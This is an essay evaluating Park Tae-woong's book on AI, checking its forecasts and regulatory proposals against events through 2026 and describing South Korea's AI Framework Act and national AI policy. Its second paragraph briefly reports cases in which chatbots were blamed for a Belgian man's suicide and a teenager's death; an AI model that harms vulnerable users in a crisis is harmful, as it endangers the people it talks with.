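Park also devotes a section to five concerns raised by Gary Marcus. Marcus has published several lists, and it is uncertain which one Park uses. Two essays he wrote just after ChatGPT's release, *AI's Jurassic Park Moment* and *The Dark Risk of Large Language Models* (both 2022), contain five worries that would fit: unlimited propaganda, false medical advice, fake websites built to sell advertising, forums swamped by plausible but wrong answers, and chatbots that harm vulnerable users.

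The record since then is mixed. By May 2025 the rating company NewsGuard had counted more than 1,200 unreliable news sites written mostly by AI. Marcus had predicted that the first death publicly tied to a chatbot would come in 2023, and that March a Belgian widow blamed one for her husband's suicide. The parents of a 16-year-old American sued OpenAI in 2025 on similar grounds. These cases show that chatbots can fail people in a crisis, but they don't establish how often chatbots make one worse. The fear of propaganda has been borne out less. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI in the elections of 2024 and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They judged that most of the deceptive ones could have been produced cheaply without AI.

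By the autumn of 2024 Marcus had expanded his concerns into a book, *Taming Silicon Valley*. Crary, Deleon Guerrero and colleagues summarize a talk about it in *Gary Marcus on Taming Silicon Valley*. The book also covers bias, privacy and copyright, so his list of concerns now looks much like the one in Park's fourth lecture.

The book's section on Microsoft covers the company's dismissal of its whole "ethics and society" team in March 2023, which Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The dismissal was part of 10,000 job cuts. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven by the end. Its job was to turn the company's principles into advice for product designers, and it had warned that an image generator could hurt artists' livelihoods. In a recording from the previous autumn, an executive told the team that his superiors wanted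 to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly.

Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI, though Park's heading could leave readers thinking the company gave up on the subject. In 2024 it reported that more than 400 employees worked on responsible AI, over half of them full time. That figure is Microsoft's own, and it doesn't show whether anyone can stop a product. The story is good evidence of commercial pressure, but it only weakly suggests that Microsoft was indifferent to responsible AI.

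No forecast about jobs is known from the 2023 edition, and the 2025 edition has no section on them.

### The six trends

Park makes most of his forecasts in the first lecture, where he names six trends: AI as an operating system, context-aware interfaces, AI as a partner, multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text), cheaper and smaller models, and humanoid robots. His publisher said in 2024 that all six were already becoming reality, which makes them fairly safe predictions.

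Park gave a date for only one of these predictions, writing that by the end of 2025 there would probably be more software that works with AI than software that does not. Nobody counts the world's software, but most of it is old code in banks, factories and government offices, so the literal claim is almost certainly false. Eurostat found that only 20 per cent of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, though some may not have noticed the AI inside products they already had. The forecast looks much better if he meant the software people spend their time in, since Windows, Office, Android, the iPhone and KakaoTalk all had AI features by the end of that year.

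When Park says AI will become an operating system, he means loosely that all software and services will connect to it. OpenAI took a step in that direction in October 2025, when it began to let other companies' apps run inside ChatGPT. AI has not become an operating system in the ordinary sense, since AI features run on top of Windows or Android.

Kim does not report Park's conclusions about the six trends in the 2026 edition. His own view is generous. He writes that AI has already become an operating system and a partner, and that humanoids are walking into factories, hospitals and living rooms.

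Two of the trends are too vague to check. Park's publisher explains the interface trend as a time when nobody will need to sort or search for information, and the partner trend as AI becoming indispensable in every human task. Neither has fully happened, and no survey could establish when it had. Samil PwC's *AI는 보이는것보다 크다* (2026) says that almost everyone now uses AI daily in some way, and cites Samsung's promise in June 2026 to bring it into the work of all its affiliates. That is wide use, but a company's promise doesn't show how much its staff depend on AI. The arrival of multimodal models is easy to confirm, but GPT-4o already handled text, images and sound when Park wrote.

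Park was right about cost and size, which are the easiest to measure. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. The smallest model able to score 60 per cent on that test shrank from 540 billion parameters in 2022 to 3.8 billion in 2024, small enough for a phone. Most of this had happened by the time the book's 2025 edition came out. The parameter counts that Park compares are a rougher guide to cost. According to the leak behind his figure for GPT-4, that model uses only about 280 billion parameters for each token. Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion, so it may be more expensive to run.

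Humanoids are well behind the others. Asia Business Daily's *When AI Gains a Body, the World Changes* (2026) describes robots boxing, climbing stairs and carrying goods at the CES trade fair in January 2026, but these were demonstrations. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, whereas factories installed 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024. Hyundai plans to bring its Atlas humanoid into American plants in stages from 2028, according to Samil PwC.

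Park also passes on a theory that humanoids matter because an AI needs a body to form a model of the world and be truly intelligent. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the strong version of this theory. A weaker version, that a machine learns to handle objects such as doors and cups through physical practice, is still plausible, and robot makers are betting on it.

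## What the book asks of regulators and of Korea

Park spreads his case for regulation over the last three lectures of the 2025 edition. Put in order, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI seeps into most areas of life.
2. A few people whom nobody elected steer its development.
3. Their companies speak well of regulation but resist duties that would bind them.
4. Societies should therefore debate what they want from AI and set rules for it, at home and internationally.

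Park also cites monopoly and biased data as reasons to regulate AI. But AI does not need its own law just because it is everywhere. Electricity is everywhere too, and countries regulate it largely through building codes and product standards. A government could deal with biased hiring software through employment law. Park's argument is stronger when he writes about the power of AI companies, because Korean employment law does not affect what a company in California decides to train next.

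He also has to assume that officials and voters would decide better than the companies, though he doesn't seem confident about the officials. According to recur, he criticises the Korean government's attempt at a green paper, and much of his advice is about how a government should consult people. Asia Business Daily noted in 2023 that the first edition already called for measures against the social shocks of AI, but it is unclear which ones.

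### The unelected super elite

Park's phrase "unelected super elite" echoes the March 2023 open letter on halting large AI experiments, which said that such decisions should not be left to unelected technology leaders. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks earlier.

Park names three sets of beliefs among this elite. Longtermism is the view that improving the very distant future is a key moral priority of our time. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Effective accelerationism is the belief that faster technological progress, above all in AI, is the best way to improve human life, and that slowing it does harm.

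In the extracts at Librairie Coréenne, Park's main objection is that the people who hold these beliefs run the world's most important AI projects, so everyone else may end up living by their ideas without knowing it. He fears a monopoly on thought as well as on technology, and gives this as another reason international rules are urgent.

Longtermism in particular worries its critics because it can make present harms seem negligible. If 100 trillion people may live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 100 million lives on average, more than almost any project could save among people alive today. A chief executive who reasons this way could disregard a job applicant rejected by a biased program.

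William MacAskill, the philosopher who did most to popularise longtermism, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that future people matter as much as people alive today. He also warns that advanced AI could let one group fix its values in place for a very long time, a fear close to Park's. The investor Marc Andreessen defends acceleration in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by arguing that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, but even if he is right, that doesn't settle who should decide whether to slow it.

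Park is less convincing when he writes as if the elite shared an ideology. Longtermists tend to want more regulation of AI, and accelerationists want less. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within five days. The episode is poor evidence of a monopoly on ideas, but it supports Park's more basic point, because a handful of people decided who would lead the best-known AI company.

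### Do companies refuse the burden?

Park accuses the industry of calling for regulation of large models, and even announcing its own commitments, while avoiding the actual burden. He borrows an argument from neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others, who wrote that if the dangers were really science fiction, companies should have no trouble accepting responsibility for them.

The argument is neat but not quite sound, because someone who is certain that a danger does not exist may still refuse to pay for annual inspections for it.

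Hinton's letter supported SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models and made developers liable for some disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. California's governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024, the day before Park's 2025 edition came out. Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) had reported that OpenAI sought weaker EU rules while Altman publicly asked for global ones. So the charge had good support when Park made it, although Anthropic had said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk had backed the bill.

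The hardest case for Park came two years later, in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the leading AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

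These would be real burdens, and a leading company is asking for them. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they bind. That may be true of the paperwork, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small rival, but it is less plausible for the waiting period, which would mostly slow whoever is ahead.

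Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the voluntary delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Park's charge is now too broad to describe what companies ask for, but it may still describe what they will accept once a bill with penalties is close to passing. An unelected executive also still chose the length of Anthropic's delay.

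### The foreign models

Park takes his method from Germany. On 22 April 2015 its labour ministry opened a public dialogue called Arbeiten 4.0 ("Work 4.0") on how digital technology would change work. The green paper that started it set out 30 questions and a timetable for a white paper by the end of 2016, according to a chapter on Germany by the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training. The ministry commissioned research and heard from citizens, academics, unions and practitioners. It published its conclusions on 28 November 2016, according to *ドイツにおける＂労働4・0＂ホワイト・ペーパー* (2017) by the Japanese metalworkers' union council (JCM). Park likes that the public discussed the questions before the government had answers to defend. However, the green paper was about work in general, and the white paper was not a law.

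Two of his examples are voluntary. The 23 Asilomar principles of 2017 include a promise that developers will cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety as they compete. Hassabis and Musk both signed, but their companies still raced each other. The Vatican's appeal is presumably the Rome Call for AI Ethics of February 2020, which asks for transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Microsoft was among the first to sign, three years before it dismissed its ethics and society team. Critics can use such texts to hold companies to their commitments, but companies face little penalty for breaking them.

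The European Union's AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models and for high-risk uses such as hiring. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Park expects the European rules to spread, and Korea's own law, which also sorts AI by risk, is some evidence that he was right. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for many high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Korea's law took effect before the original August 2026 date.

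The American Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 is the weakest of Park's examples, because it never became law. The bill would have required large companies to assess how their automated decisions affected people seeking jobs, loans or housing, and to report to the Federal Trade Commission. Neither house of Congress voted on it, and it lapsed in January 2023, well before the 2025 edition. Its sponsors have since reintroduced it without success.

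Canada's example is more modest and more useful. A 2019 directive requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire before automating decisions about people. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. The directive binds only the federal government, so Korea could copy it without any company's consent. A separate Canadian bill covering private companies lapsed in January 2025.

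### The programme for Korea

The sixth lecture contains the advice that recur found short on detail. That criticism is fair for some of the advice, but Park's request for public debate before legislation is quite specific, since the German example shows what a government should publish, in what order, and roughly how long to allow.

Korea did not follow the book's advice to ask questions before proposing answers. The National Assembly combined 19 bills into the AI Framework Act and passed it on 26 December 2024, less than three months after the 2025 edition appeared. The government also began its AI action plan with answers. According to the National AI Strategy Committee, its eight subcommittees and six task forces held about 100 meetings in three months, including one overnight debate, and had a draft by November 2025. Officials then briefed 330 organisations and invited public comments.

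Consultation on a finished draft has some use. After creators' groups objected to the use-first, pay-later idea, the final plan limited it to works for which no market exists and whose owners have not refused. But people who comment on a draft can hardly change its subject. The new AI Citizens' Forum may provide some of the missing debate, though it started nearly two years after the Assembly voted.

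Park's second request is for clear definitions. A heading in the lecture describes Korea as a society that does not define things. (The Korean word *jeongui* means both "definition" and "justice", and the bookseller's English version seems to have mistranslated it as "justice".) This is advice about a habit of mind, so recur's criticism fits it well, but the state-backed project to build Korean foundation models shows why the habit matters. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to develop "independent" models. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, partly because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. Park wants people to start by settling questions like whether a model with a foreign part counts as independent.

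For public computing, Park points to the US National AI Research Resource, which has given researchers access to powerful computers and data since a pilot began in January 2024. An American task force had estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. A Korean official could therefore copy a detailed plan, but Park's book is not known to give a budget or number of chips for a Korean version.

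The government has since set a target of acquiring at least 50,000 advanced graphics chips by the end of 2028, about three times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. It also promised a policy by March 2026 on chips reserved for scientific research. This is the closest match between Park's programme and official policy. Park wanted researchers to have access to computers, but the committee presents the American resource as part of a race towards human-level AI and uses it to argue for a Korean superintelligence institute. How much access researchers get will depend on a plan for dividing up the chips, due by the end of 2026.

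Park's fourth request concerns basic science. He writes that fewer than half of Korean universities have even one basic science department, and that talented students assume they will do their doctorates abroad. Anyone can check the figure, but Park doesn't say how many departments there should be or what they should cost. The government has since raised its research budget to a record 35.3 trillion won for 2026, after a deep cut in 2024. But the action plan for universities would turn the 58 colleges in a software programme into "AI-centred" ones and add more, which would do little for basic science departments.

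Park warns that Korea could become a developing country again because he thinks its science policy still has the pace and attitude of a latecomer. He credits the success of the United States, Germany and Britain to their universities, but being rich also helps a country afford good universities. Countries seldom stop being rich within a few years, and nothing since 2024 suggests that Korea is about to. The narrower worry that Korea would import its AI as well as train its scientists abroad was reasonable. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable American models in 2024, 15 Chinese ones and one from Korea.

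The 2026 edition may answer some of the complaint about detail, since Kim Ik-hyun mentions that it offers alternatives for procurement and schools. Officials share Park's concern about procurement. The committee observes that AI changes every three to six months, while the armed forces can take ten years or more to acquire a weapon.

### The law that Korea passed

The AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated material, with a clear notice for realistic fakes. High-impact systems are those that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including health care, energy, hiring, loans and public services. Their suppliers must manage risks, be able to explain results as far as the technology allows, protect users and keep a person in charge.

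Another duty covers the safety of very large models, defined as those whose training took at least $10^{26}$ operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives

$$6 \times 4.05 \times 10^{11} \times 1.56 \times 10^{13} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25},$$

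or well under half the threshold. The duty is therefore aimed at a few of the largest foreign developers.

Industry groups complained of vague rules and too little time to prepare, and some asked for a three-year delay. Hwang Jung-a, a member of the Assembly, proposed a bill for such a delay in April 2025. The government kept to the date but promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. A big company could easily pay that, so the industry's fear of the penalties looks exaggerated. The cost of working out whether a product counts as high-impact is a more serious problem for a small firm. In a Startup Alliance survey of 101 AI start-ups in late 2025, only 2 per cent said they were ready.

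Civil-society groups object that the law protects too few people. Unlike the European law, it has no list of banned practices, and it exempts AI used only for defence or national security. Their strongest complaint is about who counts as a user. If an employer buys a program to screen applicants, the seller has duties, but the government treats the employer as a "user" without those duties. Under the Act's general principles, the applicant, as an "affected person", should be able to get a meaningful explanation, but there is no fine for failing to provide one. *South Korea Faces Discussion and Concerns Regarding an 'AI-Based Society'*, a Heinrich Böll Foundation interview with Jang Yeo-kyung, covers both such concerns and the government's ambition to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

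Park asked for rules, and Korea now has them, sooner than most countries. They probably would not satisfy him. If companies avoid burdens, as he says, a law with a small fine and a year without any fines puts little pressure on them.

### Who makes policy now

Building an AI industry has had a higher priority. Kim Don-jeong (김돈정) of Korea University lists five AI goals among the 123 national tasks that President Lee Jae-myung's government adopted in September 2025. The five goals include more computing power, support for a Korean model and an "AI basic society" with safety and a decent life for all.

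The National AI Strategy Committee, which began work that month, turned such goals into 99 tasks and 326 recommendations. Each recommendation has a responsible ministry and a deadline, and four-fifths of the deadlines fall in 2026. The plan is specific, but a deadline for writing a plan is easier to meet than one for achieving results.

Jang Yu-mi (장유미, 2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, reports that elections drew key officials away and left senior AI posts vacant until the president filled them in August. The new presidential secretary for AI is Lee Hae-min, a former Google engineer who led work on the AI Framework Act, according to Lee Seung-hyun (이승현, 2026), in *[시론] AI 3강 달성...새 AI 컨트롤타워가 해야 할 일*.

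Ha Jung-woo, who returned as the committee's vice-chair, said in his first speech that the gains from AI must not go only to a few companies or social groups, a view close to Park Tae-woong's own. But An Se-jun (안세준, 2026), who reports the speech in *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"*, adds that Ha means to judge the committee's plans by whether they lead to actual projects, investment and industrial growth. A week later, at the committee's first anniversary, Ha promised policies that people would notice, such as better handling of taxes and complaints, as Park Jong-jin (박종진, 2026) reports in *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*.

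Early assessments of all this are favorable, but they come mostly from people close to it. In Park Jong-jin's *[AI 정책 좌담회]중소·중견기업 AX 확대…AI 컨트롤타워 역할 재편해야* (2026), a panel judges the government's first year of AI policy effective and calls for growth to spread beyond large companies and memory chips. Of the six experts, one held a post on the committee, another helped run a government agency that promotes the IT industry, and a third was Lee Hae-min, three months before her appointment.

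The overlap between Park's advice and Korean policy does not prove that his book had any influence. The first bills for a general AI law date from 2020, three years before the book, and Britain, France and Japan were also paying for public computing. Park later had a more direct way to influence policy than his book, because he became head of the committee's subcommittee on AI in the public sector in 2025.
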